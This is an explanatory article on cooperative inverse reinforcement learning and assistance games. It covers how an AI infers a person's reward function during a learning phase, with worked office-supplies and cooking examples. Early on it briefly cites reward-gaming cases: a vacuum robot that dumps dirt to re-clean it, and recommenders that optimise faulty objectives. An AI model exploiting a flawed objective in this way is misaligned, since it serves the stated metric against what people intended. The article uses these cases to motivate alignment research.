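# The learning phase in human-AI interaction: how an AI learns a person's reward function before it acts alone

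## A game in which the AI first learns and then acts alone

In AI alignment research, the learning phase is the first part of an interaction between a person who knows the goal and an AI system that does not. The person acts, and the AI watches, and may act too, to estimate the person's goals. In the deployment phase that follows, the AI acts alone, using that estimate. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the two phases mathematically as a special case of a game between a human and a robot, and theorists still use those definitions a decade later.

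AI systems need to learn goals because people are bad at writing them down. An AI system usually works from a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation and action, and picks actions that make the total large. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The best plan under that rule is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that recommender systems which promote polarising or addictive content fail in the same way, by doing well on a faulty objective. He expects such faults to do more harm as AI improves, because people will use more capable systems where more is at stake and those systems will exploit the gap between the stated goal and the intended one more effectively.

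One approach is to leave the goal unspecified and have the AI learn it from the person's behaviour. But someone who wants help usually wants to stop supervising eventually, so the AI has to learn the goal well enough to act alone.

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The reward parameter θ is the number or vector that specifies which of the possible reward functions is the person's, and the AI's belief is its probability distribution over θ. A best response is the policy that earns the most reward when the other player's policy is fixed. Planning derives behaviour from a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring the reward function from observed behaviour on the assumption that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so.

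### Why watching is not enough

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the AI watches a person, infers their reward function, then maximises it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this approach and explain both with an example about coffee.

One problem, which is easy to fix, is that an AI may adopt the person's reward function as its own. Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave an example in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI risk research. A robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively optimises the reward it infers will wash its own face and try to drink coffee. It should instead have the coffee ready the next day while the person is washing. The solution is to give the AI one fixed objective, reward for the human, and to treat everything it learns as information about what that objective contains.

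The other flaw is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person is doing the task efficiently, but watching someone make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. A good teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and perhaps demonstrate what to do about a pot left too long on the hot plate. A good learner would ask what the button with the steam symbol does. IRL doesn't account for any of this because it treats every action as the quickest route to reward. Hadfield-Menell described the same assumption differently in the AXRP interview, saying that IRL treats the behaviour as if the person did not know the robot was watching. People tend to act differently when they know it is.

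### The assistance game

An assistance game makes the person a player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their version cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL, and define it with eight elements. The table illustrates them with a cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018). In that task, the person wants either a sandwich (two bread, one meat) or tomato soup (one bread, one meat, two tomatoes) and cannot tell the AI which.

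| Element | Meaning | In the cooking task |
|---|---|---|
| S | World states, visible to both players | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| Aᴴ | The human's actions | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or nothing |
| Aᴿ | The AI's actions | The same four |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | The amounts rise by whatever the two prepared |
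| Θ | Possible values of θ, which stays fixed and which only the human sees | Sandwich or soup |
| R | The shared reward, a function of the state, both actions and θ | 1 for completing the meal the human wants, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | A starting distribution over states and θ, known to both | Nothing ready yet, and a prior probability for each meal |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 for later rewards | How much less a late meal counts |

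Play begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. The human sees θ. At each step both players observe the state and choose an action, both receive the same reward, and each observes what the other did. "Receive" needs some care here: the AI's policy takes past states and actions as its input, and rewards are not on that list, so the AI cannot simply read θ off its own score. The two policies together aim to maximise

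E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ],

the expected discounted sum of rewards, averaged over the values of θ that the prior allows.

The assumption that both players know the prior P₀ can look odd. In the peer reviews that NIPS published for *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), one reviewer found it strange that the human should know a probability distribution over the human's own goal, and suggested reading P₀ as just the AI's initial belief. That reading works for the AI's half of the problem, but the human also needs to know P₀ to plan how to teach the AI. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) explains that because both players know P₀, the human can also compute the AI's belief after any history of play, given the human policy that the AI assumes.

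The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the AI a reason to learn, although the game doesn't reward either directly. The human's total includes whatever the AI earns later, and the AI's later actions depend on its belief about θ, so the human gains by improving that belief. The AI is scored by the true θ, so it does better when it knows more about θ. In the kitchen, someone who wants soup has a reason to start with the tomatoes, because the meat is used in both recipes and wouldn't reveal which one they want. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) traces the word "cooperative" in the game's name to this incentive to behave informatively. The incentive disappears when the AI has no later decision that its belief could change. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) describes a variant that rewards inference directly, by making the accuracy of the AI's estimate the payoff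 for both players.

An earlier model had nearly all of these parts but gave the user no incentive to inform the assistant. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant sees the world and the user's actions but not the user's goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find on a computer. The two take turns, and the assistant tries to maximise the user's expected reward. The user's policy, a map from states and goals to action probabilities, is a fixed part of the problem, like the laws that govern the environment, and need not be optimal. The user's actions can still communicate the goal, since they can change the state in ways that depend on it, but the user can't communicate in response to the assistant's uncertainty, because the policy does not depend on what the assistant knows.

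*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits both groups with introducing assistance games. It trains an assistant to help people build houses in a Minecraft-like world with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments had mostly stopped at around ten. Its method partly returns to the older treatment, since it fixes a model of the human and trains the assistant as a best response to that model. In the framework's largest application so far, then, the human does not adapt to the AI's belief.

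### Reducing two players to one planner

An assistance game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, a problem in which two players see different things and cannot pool their information. General algorithms for finding the best pair of policies in such problems take time that grows doubly exponentially. The assistance game avoids the worst of this growth because the human's only private information is θ, which they learn at the start.

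Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the game to a problem for a single actor, using a device from control theory. They introduce a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the AI an action and gives the human a decision rule that specifies an action for every possible θ. The human takes the action specified for the true θ. The coordinator sees this action and, knowing the rule, can work out which values of θ would have produced it. The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single actor has an incomplete view of the world. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are only |S| × |Θ| hidden states to track. For any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy with the same total discounted reward.

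There is therefore an optimal pair of policies in which the AI's policy depends only on the current state and its current belief, and the human's policy depends on these and θ. If the AI has updated its belief correctly during the learning phase, it can discard the record of who did what and when, and keep only the belief when it starts to act alone.

Later papers differ in their interpretation of this result. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give the human a policy that depends on the state, the AI's belief and θ, which matches the 2016 statement. Laidlaw and colleagues let the human's policy depend only on the state and θ, and cite the same 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal policy has this form. This claim is stronger than the original corollary. A human who has already taught the AI something has no reason to teach it again, but a policy that doesn't depend on the AI's belief can't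 reflect this unless the state records what the AI has been taught. Omitting the belief is a reasonable enough simplification for training a large system.

Even after the reduction, the problem takes a lot of computation to solve, because the coordinator chooses among whole decision rules. With four human actions, four AI actions and two recipes, there are 4² × 4 = 64 choices at every step, and with ten recipes there are more than four million. Malik and colleagues removed the need to search through the human's decision rules. A candidate plan for the AI specifies how the AI would respond to each human action, and the human knows everything relevant, so the planner can calculate the human's best action directly for each θ and drop the other decision rules. This leaves only the AI's four actions to choose among, though planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation.

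One NIPS reviewer of the submitted draft thought the proof of the reduction was either wrong or unclear, and another called the draft's proofs hand-wavy. The underlying result about coordinators came from other researchers, and Malik's group later built working algorithms on the reduction, so the reviewers' doubts now seem to apply more to how the proof was explained than to the theorem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise the more serious reservation themselves. An optimal pair is the best the two players could do if they agreed on everything before the human saw θ. But nobody can program the human to follow their half of the agreement, and if several pairs are equally good, the two players may follow different ones.

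### Two phases

In the general game, the AI learns and helps at the same time throughout. The two-phase version comes from apprenticeship learning, an older practice in robotics that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng linked to IRL in 2004. An expert demonstrates a task such as driving, where it is hard to write down how to trade speed against following distance. The machine infers a reward function from the demonstration and then performs the task itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the corresponding game as a turn-based assistance game with a learning phase, in which the human and AI alternate, and a deployment phase, in which the AI acts independently.

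Whoever sets up the game decides when supervision ends. The shared reward gives the AI no reason to stop learning from the human, and the reduction to a single planner works just as well if the human stays to the end. In the 2016 navigation experiment, for instance, the learning phase is the first half of the time steps. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that only academics collect their training data, "hit stop" and then run the system on a test set; in practice, he said, developers keep adapting a model as their goals and the world change. Some recent theory also sets no point at which supervision ends. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a human and an assistant who interact repeatedly, with the assistant seeing only the human's actions throughout.

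Any conclusion about how an AI behaves in deployment is therefore conditional on the human providing no further evidence about θ. If the AI's owner can still step in, the game is different, and the AI's best policy may well be different too.

### The office-supplies game

The smallest example with both phases has one move in each. A human wants both paperclips and staples, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a paperclip matters relative to a staple. The AI starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ as equally likely. In the learning phase, the human makes two items. In the deployment phase, the AI, which has much larger machinery, makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Making p paperclips and q staples earns a reward of θp + (1 − θ)q, and the total reward is the sum over the two moves.

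| Who moves | Output (paperclips, staples) | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Human, learning phase | (0, 2) | 2(1 − θ) |
| Human, learning phase | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Human, learning phase | (2, 0) | 2θ |
| AI, deployment phase | (0, 90) | 90(1 − θ) |
| AI, deployment phase | (50, 50) | 50 |
| AI, deployment phase | (90, 0) | 90θ |

Almost all the value of the human's move comes from what the AI learns from it, because the AI produces so much more than the human. If θ = 0.6, a mild preference for paperclips, the human's own move can earn at most 1.2. In deployment, the AI earns 54 if it makes only paperclips and 36 if it makes only staples. Making only staples by mistake therefore loses 18, fifteen times the most that the human's move could earn.

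A NIPS reviewer asked whether the paper's conclusions from this example depend on the players having different capabilities, and in this game they do. If both players chose once from the same three outputs, the best output for the human would also be the best one for the AI, and an AI that copied the human would do as well as one that knew θ. In the actual game the players choose from different outputs, so the AI can't copy the human. It has to infer θ, which can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, from a single choice among three options. How much it can conclude depends on what it assumes about how the human chose.

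## How the AI turns human actions into beliefs about reward

The AI revises its belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Before the human moves, the AI needs its prior over θ and a human model, which is its assumption about how likely each action would be under each θ. After the human takes action a, the AI multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability of a under that θ, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

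P(θ | a) = P(a | θ) · P(θ) ÷ Σ P(a | θ′) · P(θ′),

where the sum runs over every candidate θ′. The left-hand side is the posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next action. The action affects the belief only through P(a | θ), so two AIs that start with the same prior and watch the same person can end up with very different beliefs if their human models differ.

### The noisily rational human

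The strictest human model has the person always choosing the best action. Under that model a single slip can rule out the true θ for good. The usual alternative is the Boltzmann model, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a; θ)) ÷ Σ exp(β · Q(a′; θ)).

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of action a, which is its immediate reward plus the most reward that can follow. The number β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best action. In between, the more reward a mistake loses, the less often the person makes it.

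The Boltzmann model reached this field through two papers on inverse reinforcement learning. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combined prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the Boltzmann rule to whole trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. It used the principle of maximum entropy, which is to choose the distribution that assumes the least beyond the data. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the rule similarly. If the AI knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best option by some average amount, the Boltzmann distribution adds no further assumption. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

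The office-supplies game shows the update at work. Suppose the AI considers only two values, θ = 0.2 (the human mostly wants staples) and θ = 0.8 (mostly paperclips), and gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives these probabilities for the human's move:

| Output (paperclips, staples) | Reward if θ = 0.2 | Probability if θ = 0.2 | Reward if θ = 0.8 | Probability if θ = 0.8 |
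|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | 1.6 | 0.54 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| (2, 0) | 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.6 | 0.54 |

When the human makes (0, 2), the AI's belief in θ = 0.2 rises to 0.54 ÷ (0.54 + 0.16), or about 0.77. For any β, this action multiplies the odds in favour of 0.2 by exp(1.2β), because 1.2 is the difference between the action's rewards under the two values of θ. With β = 0, the belief stays at 0.50, since a random choice carries no information. With β = 5, it rises to about 0.998. If the human had made (1, 1), the belief would not have changed at any β, because that output is equally likely under both values.

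If the human later makes (2, 0), the AI multiplies the odds by exp(−1.2β), which returns its belief to exactly 0.50. The two actions cancel exactly only because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from 0.5. With candidates 0.2 and 0.6 and β = 1, the same two actions leave the belief in 0.2 at about 0.45, because a person with a mild preference is more likely to choose staples once and paperclips once. In both cases the AI can still revise its belief, because a finite β gives every action a nonzero probability, but this may take a lot of evidence. With candidates 0.2 and 0.8, an AI that has watched ten rounds of staples needs ten rounds of paperclips to return to even odds.

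An infinite β removes this flexibility. The first (0, 2) eliminates θ = 0.8, and if the human then makes (2, 0), that action is impossible under the AI's one remaining hypothesis. If θ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the AI also can't tell a strong preference for staples from a slight one, because a perfectly rational human makes (0, 2) for every value below 0.5. Neither extreme of β is good for learning, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same in their navigation experiment.

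β also has no meaning apart from the units of reward. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so an AI that has to estimate both from a set of single choices can only pin down their product.

### Evidence other than demonstrations

Besides demonstrating a task, people compare options, nudge a robot's arm, give orders and press the off switch. Jeon and colleagues interpret all of these by the same rule, as choices that approximately maximise reward. To use the rule, a designer has to specify the options the person was choosing between and a "grounding", which maps each option to something the AI could do. The grounding is needed because the reward function scores trajectories, not sentences or button presses.

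| Human behaviour | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectories themselves |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectories themselves |
| Physical correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Command | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mix of the trajectories that satisfy it |
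| Switching off | Switch off, or do nothing | Stay put from now on, or finish the plan |

Switching the AI off is a choice of stopping over carrying on, so it is informative about reward even though it looks like the least informative signal in the table. Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that finishing its plan would earn 2 less than stopping or 2 more. With β = 1, a switch-off raises the probability that finishing is worse from 0.50 to 0.88. Under the same model, leaving the AI alone raises the probability that finishing is better to 0.88, so the AI treats being left alone as approval. That inference is only sound if the person was watching and could have reached the switch. Jeon and colleagues warn more generally that the AI doesn't observe an implicit set of options, so it may assume the wrong set and infer the wrong reward.

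What an AI learns from a command depends on which other commands it thinks the person could have given. A robot told not to go into the water could obey by standing still. But a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so, and the robot can infer this if its model includes the other things the person might have said.

Some evidence comes from people who weren't trying to communicate. An untrodden carpet beside a worn path suggests that the residents avoid walking on the carpet. Even a reward function that an engineer writes can serve as evidence about the one they intended. The AI then assumes it produces good behaviour in the situations the engineer had in mind and stays uncertain about other situations.

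To combine several signals, the AI multiplies their probabilities under each candidate reward. This assumes that the signals are independent given the reward, which seems optimistic. A person who has just corrected the robot may leave it running because of that correction, and an AI that treats the two choices as independent evidence will become overconfident about the reward.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

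Even with unlimited data, several reward functions may still fit. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which ones for each common type of data. By the paper's test, this ambiguity is harmless for a given task if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same answer in that task.

The office-supplies game passes this test in some versions and fails it in others. The AI can't tell θ = 0.1 from θ = 0.3 by watching a perfectly rational human, but it doesn't need to, because making 90 staples is its best move for any θ below 4/9. If the AI can make 70 of each item instead of 50, making only staples is still best with θ = 0.1, where it earns 81. With θ = 0.3, making only staples earns 63 and the even split earns 70. The human behaves the same way as before, so the AI can't learn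 which option is best by watching.

Longer tasks introduce two other kinds of ambiguity. The first is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and then removes it, either when the person leaves or gradually while they stay. These changes sum to the same constant along every route from a given starting point, so the person's choices don't change. The second arises when an action's outcome depends on chance. If an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, the average reward is 1 whether both outcomes have a reward of 1 or one has 0 and the other 2, so a person who maximises expected reward acts the same way in both cases.

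Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the AI knows β, these two are the only changes to the reward that leave a Boltzmann-rational policy intact. Many more changes leave a perfectly optimal policy intact. A person who makes mistakes therefore reveals more than one who never does, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how much reward they lose. With β = 1, a human with θ = 0.1 makes (0, 2) about 61 per cent of the time, against 47 per cent for θ = 0.3, and after enough rounds the AI can tell them apart. Noisy comparisons also reveal more than noiseless ones, which only give an order, and an order isn't always enough to decide between a safe option and a gamble. These results assume unlimited data and noise of exactly the Boltzmann form, which real mistakes may not follow.

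Skalse and colleagues find that most types of data leave only harmless ambiguity if the AI will act in the same environment it learned in, though noiseless comparisons are a notable exception. The ambiguity can cause errors when the environment changes. Suppose an action has two equally likely outcomes, each truly worth 1, but the AI has learned values of 0 and 2, which have the same average. If the first outcome becomes 90 per cent likely in deployment, the AI values the action at 0.2 when its true value is still 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between training and deployment, then for any expected value, some reward function fits the training data perfectly and gives the action that value in deployment. This result requires rewards that depend on the outcome of an action. In the 2016 assistance game, the reward depends only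 on the state and the two actions, which removes this source of ambiguity but not those from potential shaping and states unvisited in training. Watching people act in several different environments can further narrow the possible reward functions.

### Telling preferences from mistakes

All of this assumes that the AI knows how people turn preferences into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that has to learn this too. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which converts the reward function into a policy, biases included. The AI observes only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that converts that reward function into that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

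In the Boltzmann model, two humans with different reward functions can behave identically if β is allowed to be negative, which describes someone who tends to pick the worst option. A human with θ = 0.8 and β = −1 makes (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) with probabilities 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, and so does a human with θ = 0.2 and β = 1. An AI that starts out undecided between the two will stay undecided however many choices it observes, yet in deployment the first human wants 90 paperclips and the second wants 90 staples. Observing the human in more environments would not help, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged in every environment.

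Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. Any pair that explains the person's policy must contain enough information to reconstruct that policy. But a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into an absurd pair, such as one in which the person wants nothing and follows the policy anyway, or one in which the person is perfectly rational and gets reward for doing exactly what they did. These pairs are therefore about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing a sensible pair also adds almost no length, since it takes only two minus signs.

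They also claim that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones, though they support this with arguments and a conjecture, not a proof. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each human bias is and when it appears. For example, it has to explain why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is irrational, so the policy alone doesn't seem to settle that question. The argument is plausible, but even without it, the simplicity prior fails to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

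Some assumptions about human rationality therefore have to come from outside the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that people must already share some of them, since they often agree about what a third person wants and where that person went wrong. One such assumption is that β is positive, which rules out the reversed human in the example. The Boltzmann model can still mislead the AI, because it treats errors as random and many human errors are systematic. For example, if someone forgets to order paperclips every month, an AI using this model would take them for someone who doesn't want any.

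### When the person is still finding out

The assistance game also assumes that the human knows θ from the start, but often people don't. Someone reorganising a desk may try several arrangements before discovering which one suits them, and an AI that treats each attempt as a settled preference will learn the wrong preferences. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this case by adapting the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown average payouts. In this version, the human suggests an arm and the AI decides which arm to pull. The human then sees the payout, but the AI sees only the human's suggestions.

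If the human already knows the best arm and suggests it more often than any other, the AI can simply pull the arm suggested most often so far. Its expected total loss compared with always pulling the best arm then stays finite however long the game lasts. Chan and colleagues prove that the AI can also help a human who is still learning, provided that the human most often suggests the arm with the best average payout so far. In this case, the AI usually pulls the arm suggested most often, but it also tries every arm occasionally, and less often over time, so that the human sees them all. The average loss per round approaches zero.

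The AI can do damage if it assumes the human knows which arm is best when the human is still learning. Suppose the human always suggests the arm that looks best so far, and the AI always pulls the arm suggested most often. A few bad early results from the better arm can lead the human to stop suggesting it. The AI then keeps pulling the worse arm, so neither gathers the evidence that would correct the error. Chan and colleagues show that in some games this happens with positive probability, and the pair keeps losing reward forever.

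Experiments tested the theory on simulated humans choosing among four arms over 50 rounds. For a human who usually picks the best arm so far and occasionally a random one, an AI with the correct human model raised total reward by 2.13, while an AI that assumed the human already knew the payouts lowered it by 3.95. Assuming knowledge was worse than no help for all but one of the five learning strategies tested. For three of the five, an AI that assumed knowledge also estimated the payouts less accurately after five suggestions from the human than it had at the start.

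The humans who learned best alone were not the easiest to help. A human who repeats an arm after a win and switches after a loss does badly alone, because a single loss makes them leave the best arm. But the AI can infer from each suggestion whether the last pull paid out, so it can play as well as if it saw the payouts itself. More generally, the human's suggestions must carry enough information about which arm is best. With four arms, the AI needs at least 0.8 bits of this information to err at most a tenth of the time. In the simulations, strategies that conveyed more information led to smaller losses.

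Successful help therefore depends on exposing the human to the options, making suggestions that reflect what the human has seen, and having a roughly correct model of how the human learns. The model is the weak point. Chan and colleagues used simple rules in place of people, and an AI trained for one rule often harmed a simulated human who followed another. But one of their models helped all four learners that had room to improve, which suggests the model need not be perfect.

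### Whether there is a θ to find

The learner in the bandit has fixed preferences but hasn't discovered them yet. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) makes the more radical objection that people have no true reward function to discover. He relies on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A reward function puts every outcome on one scale. If Berlin was right, no such scale can completely represent a person's values, however much evidence the AI gathers about θ. An assistance game allows for uncertainty about which reward function a person has, but it assumes that the person has one.

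Spizzirri adds that the AI's own operation can change what people's values mean. An assistant might learn to get users' consent before it acts, then become so familiar to them that they agree to things they would once have refused. The record of consent would look fine, but the concept the AI learned would no longer cover what mattered about consent.

The best reply is that in an assistance game θ only has to rank the available options well enough for the task, not fully describe someone's values. Skalse and colleagues' test shows how easy that can be. In the office-supplies game, every θ below 4/9 supports the same decision. A person with no exact exchange rate between paperclips and staples can still clearly want staples, and the AI will serve that person well whichever θ in that range it settles on. Spizzirri himself accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded, task-specific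 tool that people monitor from outside. He also concedes that his argument doesn't prove that every fixed specification must fail.

This reply fails when the person has no preference between the AI's options. Spizzirri's example is content moderation, where free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy can conflict. He argues that keeping several objectives separate only postpones the problem, because the AI must eventually act on one option. The problem is hardly unique to assistance games, since human moderators face it too. But a human moderator can recognise that a hard case has no right answer, while an AI that is certain some θ is correct will treat the case as a gap in its data.

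Spizzirri's objection is strongest against an AI that stops learning, since he argues that a specification fails when it stops updating, which is when the deployment phase begins. This may matter very little for an AI with a narrow job and a stable environment. But an AI that acts widely enough to change people's circumstances could need evidence about preferences that nobody had formed during the learning phase.

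## How the human chooses actions that inform

A person who knows how the AI models humans can work out, before acting, what the AI would conclude from each possible action and what it would then do in deployment. They can use this to give an instructive demonstration, choosing actions with the AI's learning in mind even if those actions earn less immediate reward. In an expert demonstration, the person simply maximises immediate reward.

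### The best move in the office-supplies game

In the office-supplies game, an expert demonstrator makes two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. The expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all three outputs earn the same reward.

Suppose the AI expects this behaviour. If it sees (0, 2), it concludes that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It then makes 90 staples, which it expects to earn 67.5, compared with 50 for the even split. If it sees (2, 0), it makes 90 paperclips for the same reason. If it sees (1, 1), it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each, because making 90 of either item would earn only 45.

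A human who can predict these responses is choosing between totals for the whole game:

| Human's output | AI's response | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 90) | 92(1 − θ) |
| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | 51 |
| (2, 0) | (90, 0) | 92θ |

Making two staples is better than making one of each only when 92(1 − θ) is more than 51, so θ must be below 41/92, or about 0.446. Making two paperclips is better only when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these thresholds, which span about 11 per cent of the possible values of θ, the instructive demonstrator does best by making one of each. The expert did this only at a single value.

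For example, a human with θ = 0.49 very slightly prefers staples. Making one of each earns 1, which is 0.02 less than two staples would have earned. The AI then makes 50 of each and earns 50, which is 4.1 more than the 45.9 that 90 staples would have earned.

The human gets this better decision by giving the AI a false belief. An AI that expects expert demonstrations is now certain that θ is 0.5, although the true value is 0.49. The error does no harm here, because making 50 of each is right for both values. An AI that knew the human's actual rule would conclude only that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, and it would still make 50 of each. Its responses to the human's other two possible outputs wouldn't change either. Each player's policy is therefore a best response to the other's, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify this pair as the game's optimal equilibrium.

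The human also teaches no more than is useful, and doesn't try to distinguish values of θ that lead the AI to the same output. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with research on optimal teaching, where efficient learning is itself the objective.

### The theorem against expert demonstrations

The office-supplies game proves a more general point. Write πᴱ for the expert's policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. An AI that assumes expert demonstrations follows br(πᴱ), which means that it uses IRL to form its belief and then maximises expected reward. The human's best response to that AI is br(br(πᴱ)). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there are games with a learning phase and a deployment phase in which

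br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

In these games, IRL is the right way for the AI to learn from a human who behaves like an expert. But when the AI uses IRL, the human can teach it better by departing from expert behavior, even though IRL assumes that behavior.

One example is enough to prove the theorem, so the proof doesn't show how common such games are or how much the human gains in them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that help the system learn quickly, even though those demonstrations earn less reward. They warn that wrong assumptions about users have exposed software bugs before, and cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses.

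### How much teaching is worth

In the office-supplies game, teaching adds very little on average. If θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the players earn an average total of 69 with expert demonstrations and about 69.27 with instructive ones. They would earn about 69.28 if the AI knew θ from the start. Teaching therefore recovers nearly all of what the players lose because the AI doesn't know θ, but that loss is only about 0.4 per cent of the total.

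The loss is small because an expert demonstration already leads the AI to the right decision for most values of θ. The AI chooses wrongly only when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, and then it loses at most 5. Teaching would help more if the AI made mistakes more often or lost more from each one. For example, if the AI could make 60 of each item, the even split would be the best output for a wider range of θ, and the average gain from teaching would rise from 0.27 to 2.45. If the AI can make m of each item, the average gain is (m − 45)² ÷ 92, for m between 45 and 67.5.

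If the AI can make more than 67.5 of each item and assumes the human is an expert, the human's action no longer affects what it does. Suppose it can make 70 of each. After seeing (0, 2), it expects a reward of 67.5 from making only staples, so it makes 70 of each. It does the same after (2, 0) or (1, 1). The human may as well maximise immediate reward, and the average total is 71.5. But suppose the human made two staples only when θ was below 21/92, two paperclips only when it was above 71/92, and one of each otherwise. If the AI understood this rule, it would respond to two staples with 90 staples and to two paperclips with 90 paperclips, and the average total would be about 75.8.

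Neither player can get this gain alone. If the human adopts the new rule while the AI still expects an expert, the human loses a little reward and teaches the AI nothing. If the AI assumes the new rule while the human still behaves like an expert, it will often make 90 staples for someone who would have preferred the even split. So teaching can be very valuable even in cases where the human's best response to an AI that expects an expert is not to teach.

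In his 2021 dissertation, Hadfield-Menell found a more extreme version of this dependence in a bandit game where the human uses actions purely as messages about which arm is best. The pair can learn as well as possible if the AI decodes the messages as the human intended, but can do arbitrarily badly if it doesn't.

### Computing an instructive demonstration

The human can compare every option when there are three possible outputs, but not when a demonstration is a long path through a large environment. The exact problem is a POMDP whose state includes the AI's belief, and it is usually too hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an approximation that takes less computation. It applies when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as closeness to certain landmarks, and θ is the list of weights.

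The feature count of a trajectory τ, written φ(τ), is the total amount of each feature collected along the way. Two policies with the same expected feature counts earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. An AI that assumes expert demonstrations will therefore end up with a policy whose feature counts match those it saw in the learning phase. So the human should show it the right counts, and the rule for doing this is to choose the trajectory that maximises

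φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term, φ(τ)ᵀθ, is the reward that the demonstration earns. In the second term, φ_θ is the feature count that the AI would expect from someone with the true θ. The squared distance between φ_θ and φ(τ) measures how misleading the demonstration would be, and η sets how much the human cares about avoiding that. When η = 0, the rule gives an ordinary expert demonstration, and as η grows, the human gives up more immediate reward for a more representative demonstration.

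The two terms can conflict. Suppose a person has ten steps and can collect reward at two places, A and B, which are worth 1 and 0.8 per step. The AI expects people to make some mistakes, so it would expect someone with these preferences to average six steps at A and four at B. An expert goes straight to A and stays there, for a reward of 10 and a feature count of (10, 0). If the person instead spends six steps at A, one walking across and three at B, the reward is 8.4 and the feature count is (6, 3). The squared distance from (6, 4) is 32 for the expert's trajectory and 1 for the second. The rule selects the second trajectory over the expert's whenever η is above about 0.05.

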